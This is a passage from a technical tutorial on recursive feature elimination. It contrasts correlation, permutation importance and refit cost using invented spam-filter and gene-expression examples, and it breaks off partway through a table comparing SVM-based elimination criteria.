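# Recursive Feature Elimination for Ranking the Inputs a Classifier Relies On

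## What a feature ranking measures

Recursive feature elimination (RFE) ranks the inputs of a classifier. It trains the classifier, removes the lowest-scoring input, retrains on the rest, and repeats until none are left. The later an input is removed, the higher it ranks. Engineers use these rankings to build smaller classifiers that need fewer resources, and auditors use them to find out what an existing classifier depends on. A ranking that suits one purpose can mislead for the other, because "important" has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

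A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an example. Its inputs are features, which are properties of the example recorded as numbers. A spam filter is a classifier whose examples are emails and whose labels are "spam" and "legitimate". It is also a detector, like a malware scanner, because it flags a condition. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase* (1999), a public dataset for building spam filters, has 4,601 emails with 57 features each. Most of the features are word frequencies, such as the percentage of an email's words that match "remove". A few count punctuation or measure runs of capital letters.

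Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers (in a linear classifier, one weight per feature) so that its output fits the labels in the training data, a collection of labelled examples. A good fit to the training data is weak evidence that the classifier will work on new examples. *Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) gives the example of medical records that include each patient's social security number. That number alone determines every diagnosis in the training data but is useless for diagnosing a new patient. Practitioners therefore keep some labelled examples out of training, called held-out data, and measure the classifier's error on them.

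Even held-out data can share a quirk with the training data. The legitimate emails in Spambase came from filed work and personal mail, so the word "george" and the area code "650" both indicate that an email is legitimate. These indicators are useful in a personal filter, but for a general one they just reflect where the emails were collected. According to the repository's notes, a general filter would require either hiding such words or gathering a much wider range of legitimate mail.

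### Association, reliance and refit cost

The simplest meaning of importance is association: how closely a feature's values go together with the label. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient,

$$R_j = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(X_j, Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(X_j)\,\mathrm{var}(Y)}},$$

where $X_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and $Y$ is the label, coded as +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. It runs from −1 to 1. Rankings normally use its square, since a word that marks legitimate mail is as helpful as one that marks spam. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, the standard survey of the field, point out that correlation detects only straight-line relationships; mutual information, a more general measure of dependence, catches others but is harder to estimate. No classifier appears anywhere in the formula. Association is a property of the data.

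Reliance is a property of one finished classifier: how much its output or accuracy depends on the feature. The common way to measure it is permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees). Take the trained classifier $f$ and record its error. Then shuffle the values of feature $j$ across the emails, so that each email carries some other email's value, and record the error again without retraining:

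$$\mathrm{PI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(\tilde{X}_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big].$$

Here $L$ is the error on a single example, $\tilde{X}_j$ is the shuffled feature and $X_{-j}$ is all the other features. The result of a single shuffle depends on chance, so analysts average over several. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prefer a ratio to a difference. A ratio of 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means that the error doesn't change.

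Refit cost is the accuracy lost when someone deletes the feature and trains the classifier again without it:

$$\mathrm{RC}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big].$$

The formula resembles the one for permutation importance, but $f_{-j}$ is a second classifier, trained by the same method on the reduced data. Statisticians call this quantity leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. Fisher and his co-authors observe that a number computed from two models cannot measure how much either one relies on the feature. They call LOCO "algorithm reliance" because the two models share a training algorithm. Scoring $p$ features this way takes $p + 1$ training runs, while permutation importance takes one.

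Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a software package for computing these scores, distinguish three things an analyst may want to explain: a single fitted model, the models that a training method tends to produce from data of this kind, and the true relation between features and label. Permutation importance on a finished classifier addresses the single model. Refitting addresses the training method and, with enough data, can also address the true relation. According to *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the increase in squared error from refitting without a feature converges to a quantity that depends only on the population, provided that the models with and without the feature each approach the best possible predictor for their inputs. RFE retrains at every step, so its ranking describes what a family of classifiers can do with the data. It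 may not describe the particular filter already running on a mail server.

### One filter, three rankings

An invented spam filter illustrates the differences. Its three inputs record whether an email contains "george", "650" and "remove" (+1 if so, −1 if not). Half the emails are spam, and each word occurs in half of them. "George" has a correlation of −0.6 with spam, "remove" has a correlation of 0.4, and the two words are uncorrelated with each other. "650" occurs in exactly the same emails as "george" because both come from one man's signature. The filter is trained on so much mail that its training error and held-out error are the same.

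Training by least squares can produce the score

$$f = -0.6\,(\text{george}) + 0\,(\text{650}) + 0.4\,(\text{remove}),$$

with a mean squared error of 0.48, against 1 for a constant guess of zero. For linear models of this kind Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give a shortcut: the expected permutation importance, summed over the training examples, is $2\hat{\beta}_j^2 \sum_i (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j)^2$, or twice the squared weight times the feature's spread. The spread is 1 per email here, so the importance per email is just twice the squared weight.

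| Feature | Squared correlation with label | Permutation importance | Refit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "george" | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0 |
| "650" | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| "remove" | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

"650" is as informative as any feature in the data, but this filter doesn't use it. The filter uses "George" most, yet deleting "George" doesn't hurt performance after retraining, because the retrained filter puts that weight on "650" instead. Of the three, "remove" has the weakest association with the label, but it is the only one whose deletion hurts performance after retraining.

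Even for "remove", which no other feature can replace, permutation importance is twice the increase in error from retraining without it. Shuffling eliminates the 0.16 that the feature contributed and adds the same amount again in noise, because the filter still applies the feature's weight to values from other emails. Retraining without the feature drops that weight and so avoids the noise.

The zeros in the last column also depend on which other features are in the model. If "650" has already been removed and the filter retrained, removing "george" and retraining again lowers performance by 0.36 instead of 0. Dropping both words at once would therefore lose 0.36 of the filter's 0.52 advantage over a constant guess, or about 69 per cent. This is the main argument for removing features one at a time and scoring again after each removal.

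A classifier's reliance on a feature can also vary between training runs. A different run might split the weight, putting −0.3 on each of "george" and "650". This filter would give every email in the data exactly the same score as the original, but the permutation importance of each of the two words would now be 0.18, and "remove" would rank first with 0.32. Fisher and colleagues consider this normal because many models fit a dataset about equally well and rely on different features. They therefore propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance found among all the good models in a class. That range is appropriate when the actual classifier is unavailable, but an auditor who has the classifier needs to know its own reliance, however many equally accurate alternatives exist.

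A feature's importance also depends on the error measure. Suppose the filter labels every email with a positive score as spam, and the analyst counts mislabelled emails instead of using squared error. The weight on "george" is always larger in magnitude than the weight on "remove", so shuffling or deleting "remove" changes no labels. Its permutation importance and the increase in error from refitting without it both fall to zero.

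Such disagreements occur in ordinary data. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) trained a random forest to predict daily bike rentals from 12 features over 731 days. The model explained 90 per cent of the variance in the test data. Two measures, permutation importance and the loss in performance when the model is refitted without a feature, both placed temperature, season, humidity and days since the records began among the top six features, but in different orders.

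A feature can also have no association with the label and still be indispensable. Suppose an email is spam when exactly one of two switches is on. Neither switch alone correlates with the label, but together they determine it. Shuffling either switch's values ruins a perfect classifier, and so does retraining it without that switch. Guyon and Elisseeff use the same example to warn against discarding features based on their individual scores.

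The opposite error, a high score for a worthless feature, is more disputed. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) argues that any method that alters inputs without refitting must assign positive importance to every feature the model uses, including features with no part in the true relation, whereas refitting can give such features a score of zero. This claim is too broad for held-out data. If a feature is independent of the label and of every other feature, shuffling it replaces noise with equivalent noise and leaves the expected error unchanged. But shuffling can inflate a worthless feature's score when that feature depends on another one. Ewald and colleagues construct a model that outputs the difference between two identical features, both unrelated to the label. The difference is always zero, so the features do no harm. Shuffling one of them turns the difference into noise,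 which raises the squared error from 1 to 3 and gives the feature an importance of 2. The shuffled examples pair values that never occur together in the data. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model with inputs for sex and pregnancy, which permutation would test on pregnant men.

### Relevant features and useful ones

Kohavi and John defined much of this vocabulary. They call a feature strongly relevant if its value changes the probability of the label even when every other feature is known. A feature is weakly relevant if it fails that test but changes the probability given some subset of the others. All other features are irrelevant. In the invented filter, "remove" is strongly relevant, while "george" and "650" are weakly relevant because each is redundant only when the other is present.

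Relevance in this sense doesn't depend on the training method, but usefulness does, because a feature is useful if it belongs to the set that gives a particular method its best accuracy. Kohavi and John show that a relevant feature can be useless and an irrelevant one useful. Suppose there are three yes-or-no features, and the label is "yes" when the third is "yes" or when the first two both are. All three are strongly relevant, but a method that can only express rules of the form "this and that" does best with the third feature alone, which is right in seven cases out of eight. Adding either of the others lowers its accuracy. A feature that always equals 1 carries no information, but a linear classifier with its threshold fixed at zero may need it to shift its decision boundary. Kohavi and John think cases like the constant feature are rare in practice. Relevant features that aren't useful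 are common because real features overlap, so a feature's absence from a selected subset is poor evidence that it has no connection with the label.

### Filters, wrappers and embedded methods

Methods for choosing features differ in how they involve the classifier. A filter method scores features from the data before training, for example by correlation. A wrapper method trains the classifier on candidate subsets of features and compares the accuracies, treating the training method as a black box. An embedded method selects features during training, as a decision tree does when it picks which features to split on.

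Filters are fast, which matters in fields such as genetics, where Guyon and Elisseeff describe datasets with 6,000 to 60,000 variables and fewer than 100 patients. But filters select features without testing how well the classifier performs with them. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994) showed this problem with an artificial dataset in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*. Four features determine the label exactly, a fifth is random, and a sixth matches the label 75 per cent of the time. A filter will generally select the sixth. The decision-tree program C4.5 also selects it, putting it at the root of the tree, which splits the 32 training examples badly and leads to the wrong rule. Without that feature, C4.5 finds the correct tree. Kohavi and John's 1997 article developed the remedy, the wrapper, into a general method and made it popular. A wrapper chooses features for a given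 classifier by measuring how accurate that classifier is with them.

Trying every subset of features becomes impractical as the number of features $p$ grows. Each feature is either in or out, which gives $2^p - 1$ non-empty subsets. At $p = 30$ that is 1,073,741,823 subsets, and a computer that trained one classifier per second would need 34 years to try them all. The 57 features of Spambase give about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ subsets. Finding the best subset is also NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as $p$ grows.

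Wrappers therefore search greedily, making the best single change at each step without undoing earlier ones. Forward selection adds features to an empty set, and backward elimination removes them from the full set. With $p$ features, trying every possible removal at every step takes $p(p+1)/2$ trainings, or 465 for 30 features.

Kohavi and John tested greedy forward selection wrapped around a simple decision-tree method. Average accuracy rose from 84.5 to 86.7 per cent on eight real datasets, but fell from 86.1 to 76.5 per cent on six artificial ones, most of them designed around interactions between features. On some of the artificial datasets, no single feature improved on guessing the more common label, so the search stopped before choosing any. Best-first search, which can return to earlier candidates, did much better. Searching backward from the full set should in theory catch interacting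 features more easily, because they are all present at the start, but Kohavi and John began most of their searches from the empty set because classifiers with few features train much faster. RFE makes backward search practical by taking its scores from the classifier it has just trained, so each removal needs one training run instead of one for every candidate.

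## How recursive feature elimination works

In its original form, RFE scores each feature by the square of its weight in the newly trained classifier. *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines* (Guyon, Weston and colleagues, 2002) introduced the method for data from DNA microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in one tissue sample. Each gene is a feature, each sample is an example, and the label is the diagnosis. A usable diagnostic test should need only a few genes, because measuring each one costs money and biologists have to check that it makes sense.

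### The algorithm

The input is a set of labelled examples with $p$ features, together with a method for training a linear classifier. The output is a list of all $p$ features, best first.

1. Put the features on one scale: subtract each feature's mean over the training examples and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Train the classifier on the features that remain.
3. Square the weight of each remaining feature.
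4. Remove the feature with the smallest square and write it at the top of the list, above everything removed before it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no features remain.

The first $m$ entries of the finished list form a subset, and each subset contains all the smaller ones. The list does not determine how many features to keep, so an analyst trains a classifier on each subset and plots its error on held-out data against the number of features, which gives an elimination curve.

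Recursive feature elimination trains the classifier once per removal, so ranking 7,129 genes takes 7,129 training runs. A wrapper that tries every possible removal at every step would need about 25 million. Guyon and colleagues' program, running on a Pentium processor, took 15 minutes to rank 2,000 genes from 62 samples and three hours to rank 7,129 genes from 72 samples. Ranking by correlation took about a second. Guyon and colleagues considered a few hours acceptable because collecting the data can take months or years.

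### The linear support vector machine

Guyon and colleagues used a linear support vector machine (SVM) as the classifier. Like any linear classifier, it computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant,

$$D(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

and assigns the label by the sign of the result. When there are more features than examples, many different weight vectors usually separate the training data without error. The SVM picks the one that leaves the widest empty band, called the margin, between the two classes. With labels $y_k$ coded as +1 and −1, training means minimising

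$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_k (w \cdot x_k + b) \ge 1 \ \text{for every example } k.$$

The width of the margin is $2/\lVert w \rVert$, so small weights mean a wide margin. If no boundary separates the classes, a "soft-margin" version allows violations of the constraints but penalizes them. The penalty hardly mattered for the gene data, where the classes remained separable until only a few genes were left.

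Only the examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors, determine its position. The weight vector is a weighted sum of them, $w = \sum_k \alpha_k y_k x_k$, where $\alpha_k$ is zero for every other example. Training needs the dot products between pairs of examples, which for 62 samples form a 62 by 62 table regardless of the number of genes. After removing a gene, the program can subtract that gene's contribution from the table instead of recomputing the table. This made retraining thousands of times feasible in 2002.

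### Why the features need one scale

A weight depends on the units of its feature. If a spam filter records the frequency of "remove" as a fraction of an email's words instead of a percentage, the values become 100 times smaller. In a least-squares classifier, the weight then becomes 100 times larger, which leaves the predictions unchanged but multiplies the squared weight by 10,000. Changing a feature's units can therefore move it up or down the ranking.

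The units also affect an SVM's predictions. Training penalises large weights, which puts features with small values at a disadvantage because they need large weights to have any influence. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes both effects. Guyon and colleagues report that this preprocessing strongly affected their results.

### Why the criterion is the squared weight

The argument for squaring the weights comes from work on shrinking neural networks. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla wanted to delete the parameters whose removal would increase the training error least. Deleting each parameter in turn and measuring the error would have taken too long, so they estimated the increase from the shape of the error function around the trained network.

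Let $J$ be the training cost and let $\delta_i$ be a small change in weight $i$. To second order, the change in cost is

$$\Delta J \approx \sum_i g_i \delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta_i^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \ne j} h_{ij}\,\delta_i \delta_j,$$

where $g_i$ is the slope of the cost in the direction of weight $i$ and the $h$ terms are its second derivatives, or curvatures. Three steps simplify this:

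- Training has reached a minimum, so every slope $g_i$ is zero and the first sum vanishes.
- Deleting feature $i$ means setting $\delta_i = -w_i$. If all the other weights stay fixed, their changes are zero and the last sum vanishes too.
- What remains is $\tfrac{1}{2} h_{ii} w_i^2$, which Le Cun and colleagues call the saliency of the parameter.

In a neural network, the curvature of the loss differs between parameters, so a small weight can matter more than a large one. In a least-squares linear classifier, the loss is exactly quadratic, so the formula is exact, and the curvature for feature $i$ is twice the feature's variance. Standardised features all have a variance of 1, so deleting feature $i$ increases the mean squared error by $w_i^2$.

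This is half the feature's permutation importance, so at each step RFE with least squares removes the feature the current classifier relies on least by that measure. Rankings from RFE and permutation importance differ after the first removal, when RFE retrains the classifier.

### A worked example with a suppressor

Suppose a spam filter has three standardised features: the number of links in an email, the email's length, and the number of exclamation marks. As in the earlier filter, the numbers are invented and half the emails are spam. Links correlate with the label at 0.6, length at 0, and exclamation marks at 0.3. Longer emails contain more links, so length and links correlate at 0.6. Exclamation marks are uncorrelated with both.

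The least-squares weights solve three equations, one per feature:

$$w_1 + 0.6\,w_2 = 0.6, \qquad 0.6\,w_1 + w_2 = 0, \qquad w_3 = 0.3.$$

The second equation gives $w_2 = -0.6\,w_1$. Substituting this into the first gives $0.64\,w_1 = 0.6$, so $w_1 = 0.9375$ and $w_2 = -0.5625$.

| Feature | Correlation with label | Weight | Squared weight | Refit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Links | 0.6 | 0.9375 | 0.879 | 0.5625 |
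| 2. Length | 0 | −0.5625 | 0.316 | 0.2025 |
| 3. Exclamation marks | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

RFE removes exclamation marks first. Retraining doesn't change the weights on links and length, because exclamation marks are uncorrelated with both. RFE then removes length, so it ranks links first, length second and exclamation marks third. A filter that ranks by squared correlation also puts links first, but it puts exclamation marks second and length third.

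RFE makes the right choice for a two-feature classifier, because links and length together leave a mean squared error of 0.4375, while links and exclamation marks leave 0.55. Length alone does not predict spam, but it helps interpret the link count, which can be high either because an email is spam or just because it is long. The negative weight on length corrects for this, so the classifier effectively judges whether an email has many links for its size. A feature that helps by cancelling noise in another feature is called a suppressor.

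The full classifier has a mean squared error of 0.3475. Deleting length and leaving the other weights alone raises the error by 0.316, the squared weight of length, to 0.664. But the weight of 0.9375 on links was suitable only while length was there to correct it. Retraining without length lowers that weight to 0.6 and the error to 0.55, which is 0.2025 above the full classifier's. The squared-weight criterion overstates the loss from removing length by more than half because it holds the other weights fixed.

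Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, derived a formula that lets the other weights adjust. The increase in cost from deleting weight $q$ is then

$$L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of all the second derivatives. For standardised features and least squares, this is the squared weight divided by the matching diagonal entry of the inverse correlation matrix. For length that entry is 1.5625, and 0.3164 / 1.5625 = 0.2025. For exclamation marks it is 1, so the squared weight and the refit cost agree. The entry is never below 1, which means that with least squares the squared weight can overstate the refit cost on the training data but not understate it.

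The formula requires inverting a matrix, which is impossible when features outnumber examples, as they do in gene data. Hassibi and Stork make the matrix invertible by adding a small constant to its diagonal, but for 7,129 genes it would still have about 51 million entries, whereas ranking features by their squared weights doesn't require a matrix of that size.

For an SVM, the inequality is reversed. Guyon and colleagues justify using the squared weight by holding the coefficients $\alpha_k$ fixed while deleting a feature, which changes the training cost by $\tfrac{1}{2}w_i^2$. Training an SVM is equivalent to maximising a function of those coefficients, and the old coefficients are still allowed after the deletion. Retraining therefore can't lower the function's value, so the true increase in training cost is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}w_i^2$. However, that cost measures the loss of margin,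 and a narrower margin doesn't always mean more errors on new examples.

Suppressors also make the choice of scale matter more. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two channels of simulated brain recordings. The first channel averages 1.5 under one experimental condition and −1.5 under the other. The second averages zero under both but shares noise with the first. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and the classifier's output correlates with the condition at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

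If RFE ran on these raw measurements, it would discard the first channel and keep the second, which contains no information about the condition. This is because the second channel varies much less than the first. On standardised data, the first channel has more than twice the weight of the second, so RFE correctly removes the second channel before the first.

A suppressor's high rank correctly shows that it helps the classifier, but it is easy to misread as a sign that the suppressor itself distinguishes the classes. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses classifier weights to decide which brain tissue is involved in a function and cuts in the wrong place. The same misreading affects explanations of finished models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) treats the credit that explanation methods give to suppressors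 as false positives. Length belongs on a list of what the spam filter needs to work well, but not on a list of properties that distinguish spam.

### The original experiments

Guyon and colleagues tested RFE on two public datasets. Their baseline was the ranking method that Golub and colleagues had used for leukaemia in 1999. It scores each gene separately, dividing the difference between the gene's means in the two classes by the sum of its standard deviations in those classes.

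The leukaemia data covers 7,129 genes and two types of the disease, acute lymphoblastic (ALL) and acute myeloid (AML). The training set contains 38 bone marrow samples, 27 of them ALL. The 34 test samples, 20 of them ALL, were prepared under different laboratory conditions and include ten blood samples. Guyon and her co-authors used the training set to rank the genes and train SVMs on gene subsets of various sizes, then measured the SVMs' accuracy on the test set.

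| Genes kept | Test accuracy, RFE genes | Test accuracy, baseline genes |
|---|---|---|
| 7,129 (all) | 85% | 85% |
| 4,096 | 71% | 74% |
| 1,024 | 94% | 94% |
| 256 | 94% | 91% |
| 64 | 94% | 97% |
| 16 | 100% | 94% |
| 8 | 100% | 91% |
| 4 | 91% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 1 | 79% | 79% |

The advantage of RFE appears mainly in the small subsets. At its best it made no errors, with 8 or 16 genes, while the baseline made one error with 64. A difference of one error in 34 samples is weak evidence, and the paper's significance test gave only 84 per cent confidence in it. A stricter comparison favoured RFE more clearly, with 99 per cent confidence. It counted how many of the least certain samples would have to be left undiagnosed for the SVM to avoid all errors, which was six of the 34 with baseline genes and none with RFE genes.

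To test whether the better results came from the genes or the classifier, Guyon and colleagues also trained the baseline's classifier on the RFE genes. At its best, it also made no errors, using 64 genes. With the best set of baseline genes, each classifier made one error. The choice of genes therefore mattered more than the choice of classifier. In subsets of 16 genes or fewer, at most a quarter of the genes selected by the two methods were the same.

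The best-known leukaemia result comes from a different design, which ranked the genes on all 72 samples combined and then estimated the error by leave-one-out. This method trains on all samples but one, tests on that one, and repeats the process for every sample. With two genes, Zyxin and MacMarcks, the classifier made no errors, while the baseline needed 64 genes to get down to one error. On the earlier split, where the test samples were not used in the ranking, a classifier using RFE's two top-ranked genes misclassified four of the 34 test samples.

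The colon cancer data has 2,000 genes and 62 tissue samples, 40 of them cancerous. When trained on a random half of the samples and tested on the other half, SVMs using 8 genes chosen by RFE made 3 errors on the 31 test samples, while the baseline made 6 with 16 genes. In leave-one-out cross-validation on all 62 samples, RFE reached 98 per cent accuracy with 4 genes, against 86 per cent for the baseline. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, challenged error estimates of this kind because the samples used to test the classifier had already been used to choose its genes.

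The colon data also contains a misleading signal, much like "george" in the spam data. Tumours consist largely of epithelial cells, while normal colon tissue contains a lot of smooth muscle. A classifier can therefore separate most of the samples by detecting muscle, which would not help find genes related to cancer. When Guyon and colleagues trained on 31 samples, both RFE and the baseline ranked a smooth muscle gene first, and most of the misclassified samples had unusual muscle content for their class.

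With all 62 samples, the rankings diverged. The highest-ranked smooth muscle gene came 41st under RFE with an SVM and 5th under the baseline. Guyon and her co-authors also ran RFE with two other linear classifiers, and this gene came 4th with linear discriminant analysis and 1st with least squares. The gene's rank therefore depended heavily on the training method, even though all three versions of RFE reached 100 per cent leave-one-out accuracy for at least one number of genes.

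The authors' explanation is that an SVM depends on borderline examples, while the other methods fit the typical ones. Most tumours have little muscle, so muscle content looks like a good indicator on average. The exceptions tend to become support vectors, which leads the SVM to give muscle content less weight. Among the seven support vectors of their seven-gene classifier, muscle content showed no clear relation to the diagnosis. This explanation is plausible, but the authors support it only with this comparison and a constructed two-feature example. They also note that if outliers have that much influence, a few mislabelled samples could distort the ranking.

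They then searched the medical literature for the seven top-ranked colon genes and found a possible link to cancer for each. This is weak support, since a determined search can connect many genes to cancer, and no laboratory experiment checked the links. One of the seven resembles a gene from the parasite *Trypanosoma brucei*. They first suspected an error, then found a report that patients with a trypanosome infection resist colon cancer. But the title of the work they cite describes an experiment on rats with a different species, *Trypanosoma cruzi*.

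### Removing features in chunks

Removing one feature at a time is slow when there are many features, so analysts often remove several per step. In the leukaemia experiments, Guyon and colleagues cut the 7,129 genes to 4,096, the nearest lower power of two, and then halved the number at each step. This takes 14 training runs instead of 7,129, but it ranks subsets of genes rather than individual genes. For example, the eight genes removed when the set shrinks from 16 to 8 can be ordered only by their weights at that step.

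Removing features in chunks is also riskier, because the squared weight estimates the effect of a single deletion. When several features are deleted at once, the products $h_{ij}\delta_i\delta_j$ no longer vanish. In the email example, the squared weights of links and length add up to 1.195, but deleting both raises the error by only 0.5625. For two features that share the same information and have weights of the same sign, the sum instead underestimates the increase in error.

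In the digit-recognition network of Le Cun and colleagues, which had 2,578 parameters, the summed saliencies of the deleted parameters predicted the increase in training error well for about the first 800 deletions, or 30 per cent of the total, but increasingly underestimated it after that. When they retrained the network after deletion, they could remove about 1,500 parameters, or 60 per cent, with almost no change in error on either the training or the test data. Retraining updates the saliencies to account for the parameters already deleted, and it also reverses some of the increase in error.

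In the gene experiments, retraining made the most difference near the end of elimination. Guyon and colleagues compared RFE on the colon data with a static ranking, which trains once on all the genes and sorts them by squared weight. RFE gave better small subsets with all three linear classifiers. With the baseline's correlation score, elimination doesn't change the ranking, since a gene's score doesn't depend on which other genes remain. Removing genes one at a time also worked better than removing them in chunks, but the difference was significant only for subsets of fewer than 100 genes.

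They therefore suggest removing features in chunks at first, then one at a time once a few hundred remain. For the leukaemia genes, halving the set until 256 remain and then removing one at a time would take 261 training runs. This saves over 96 per cent of the training runs and keeps the finer steps for the part of the ranking where they matter.

### Why the best features may not form the best subset

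The email example showed that a feature that is useless alone can belong in the best pair. The best single feature may also be left out of the best pair. Suppose feature A is the label plus some noise, and feature B is the label minus the same noise, both scaled to unit variance. If the noise and the label have equal variance, A and B each correlate with the label at 0.71. Feature C correlates with the label at 0.8, and its noise is independent of the noise in A and B.

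C is the best single feature, with a mean squared error of 0.36, compared with 0.5 for A or B. But adding A and B cancels the noise, so together they have an error of zero. A filter picks C first and then A or B, which leaves an error of about 0.26. RFE starts with all three features and gives C a weight of zero because A and B already determine the label. It therefore removes C first and keeps the best pair. If it continues to a single feature, it has to drop A or B, and the one that remains has an error of 0.5, which is worse than C's.

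No ranking could have given the best subset at both sizes, because a ranking produces nested subsets and the best single feature isn't in the best pair. Guyon and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that the top features in an RFE ranking are good as a group but not necessarily strong individually.

A greedy method also can't undo a bad deletion. Hassibi and Stork trained a network with nine weights to detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. In the case they illustrate, deleting either the smallest weight or the weight with the lowest saliency left a network that could not do the task even after retraining. They found a weight the network did not need by using a formula that accounts for how the other weights would adjust.

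A more thorough search avoids these limits in principle, but it can do worse with so few examples. Guyon and colleagues exhaustively tried combinations of leukaemia genes from a set that RFE had selected. They easily found a pair with zero leave-one-out error on the 38 training samples and a very wide margin, but it misclassified 13 of the 34 test samples. Labelling every test sample ALL would have produced 14 errors, and RFE's own top two genes produced four. Among many candidate pairs, some will fit 38 samples by luck, and an exhaustive search is likely to find them. RFE considers only one subset of each size, which limits its opportunities to overfit, although Guyon and colleagues say they had no precise theory of why it performed so well.

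## Other elimination criteria and search orders

Ranking by squared weights assumes that the classifier has one weight per feature and that a weighted sum can express the rule. The second assumption fails for exclusive-or, such as when an email is spam if exactly one of two on/off features is on. A linear classifier trained on such emails gives both features a weight of zero, the same as an irrelevant feature, so RFE discards all of these features in arbitrary order. A non-linear classifier can learn the rule but has no single weight per feature to square, so RFE needs a different ranking criterion to use it.

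### Deleting a feature from a kernel

An SVM becomes non-linear when a kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are, replaces the dot product. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$K(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width $\sigma$ controls how fast it falls. The weight vector $w$ now belongs to an abstract space with no direct link to the original features, but its squared length is still easy to compute from the training examples:

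$$\lVert w \rVert^2 = \sum_{k,l} \alpha_k \alpha_l\, y_k y_l\, K(x_k, x_l).$$

To score feature $i$, the program computes this sum again with the feature deleted from every example and the coefficients $\alpha_k$ held fixed. The score is the size of the change,

$$c_i = \Big|\, \lVert w \rVert^2 - \sum_{k,l} \alpha_k \alpha_l\, y_k y_l\, K^{(-i)}(x_k, x_l) \Big|.$$

When the kernel is the dot product, $c_i$ equals $w_i^2$, the original criterion. Because the coefficients stay fixed, each removal still needs only one training run.

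Suppose the exclusive-or emails have a third, irrelevant switch, all eight combinations are equally common, and each switch on which two emails differ halves their similarity. By symmetry, every example gets the same coefficient $\alpha$, and the squared length is $3\alpha^2$. Deleting either switch that determines the label lowers the squared length to 0, while deleting the irrelevant switch raises it to $4\alpha^2$. The scores are therefore $3\alpha^2$, $3\alpha^2$ and $\alpha^2$, and RFE correctly removes the irrelevant switch first.

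The increase from 3 to 4 could not happen with a linear kernel. Deleting a feature brings examples closer together, which raises their Gaussian similarities and can lengthen or shorten $w$ depending on their labels. Aksu, Miller and Kesidis, in *Margin-Based Feature Selection Techniques for Support Vector Machine Classification*, point out that a program that omits the absolute value will remove whichever feature's deletion lengthens $w$ the most. On the UCI repository's cylinder dataset, restoring the absolute value gave wider margins and slightly better test accuracy. All the plotted test errors lie between about 35 and 37 per cent, and assigning every test example to the larger class would give an error of 35.5 per cent.

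### Criteria based on error bounds

The length of $w$ is only indirectly related to errors on new examples. In *Variable Selection Using SVM-based Criteria*, Rakotomamonjy (2003) tested whether upper bounds on the leave-one-out error make better criteria. Under the radius/margin bound, the number of leave-one-out errors is at most $4R^2\lVert w \rVert^2$, where $R$ is the radius of the smallest sphere that contains all the training examples in the kernel's space. The span bound is tighter and sums $\alpha_p S_p^2$ over the support vectors, where $S_p$ measures how far support vector $p$ lies from combinations of the others.

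Each quantity can yield a score in two ways. One is to recompute it with the feature deleted, as above. The other is to multiply the feature by a factor $\nu_i$, initially 1, and calculate how fast the quantity changes as $\nu_i$ changes. For $\lVert w \rVert^2$ with a Gaussian kernel, this derivative has the size

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big|\sum_{k,l} \alpha_k \alpha_l\, y_k y_l\,(x_{ki} - x_{li})^2 K(x_k, x_l)\Big|.$$

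For a linear SVM, the derivative gives the same ranking as the squared weight.

Rakotomamonjy's non-linear test problem has 52 features, only two of which are relevant. He ranked the features on small training sets, trained an SVM with a Gaussian kernel on the top two, and averaged the test error over 100 trials.

| Criterion | Error, 30 examples | Error, 50 examples | Error, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
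| None (all 52 features) | 47.8% | 46.8% | 45.5% |
| Correlation filter | 49.1% | 48.8% | 49.5% |
| Length of $w$, coefficients fixed | 24.4% | 8.8% | 6.1% |
| Length of $w$, retrained for each candidate | 33.3% | 9.6% | 4.2% |
| Derivative of the length of $w$ | 18.6% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Radius/margin bound, coefficients fixed | 21.5% | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Span bound, coefficients fixed | 49.2% | 49.4% | 47.1% |

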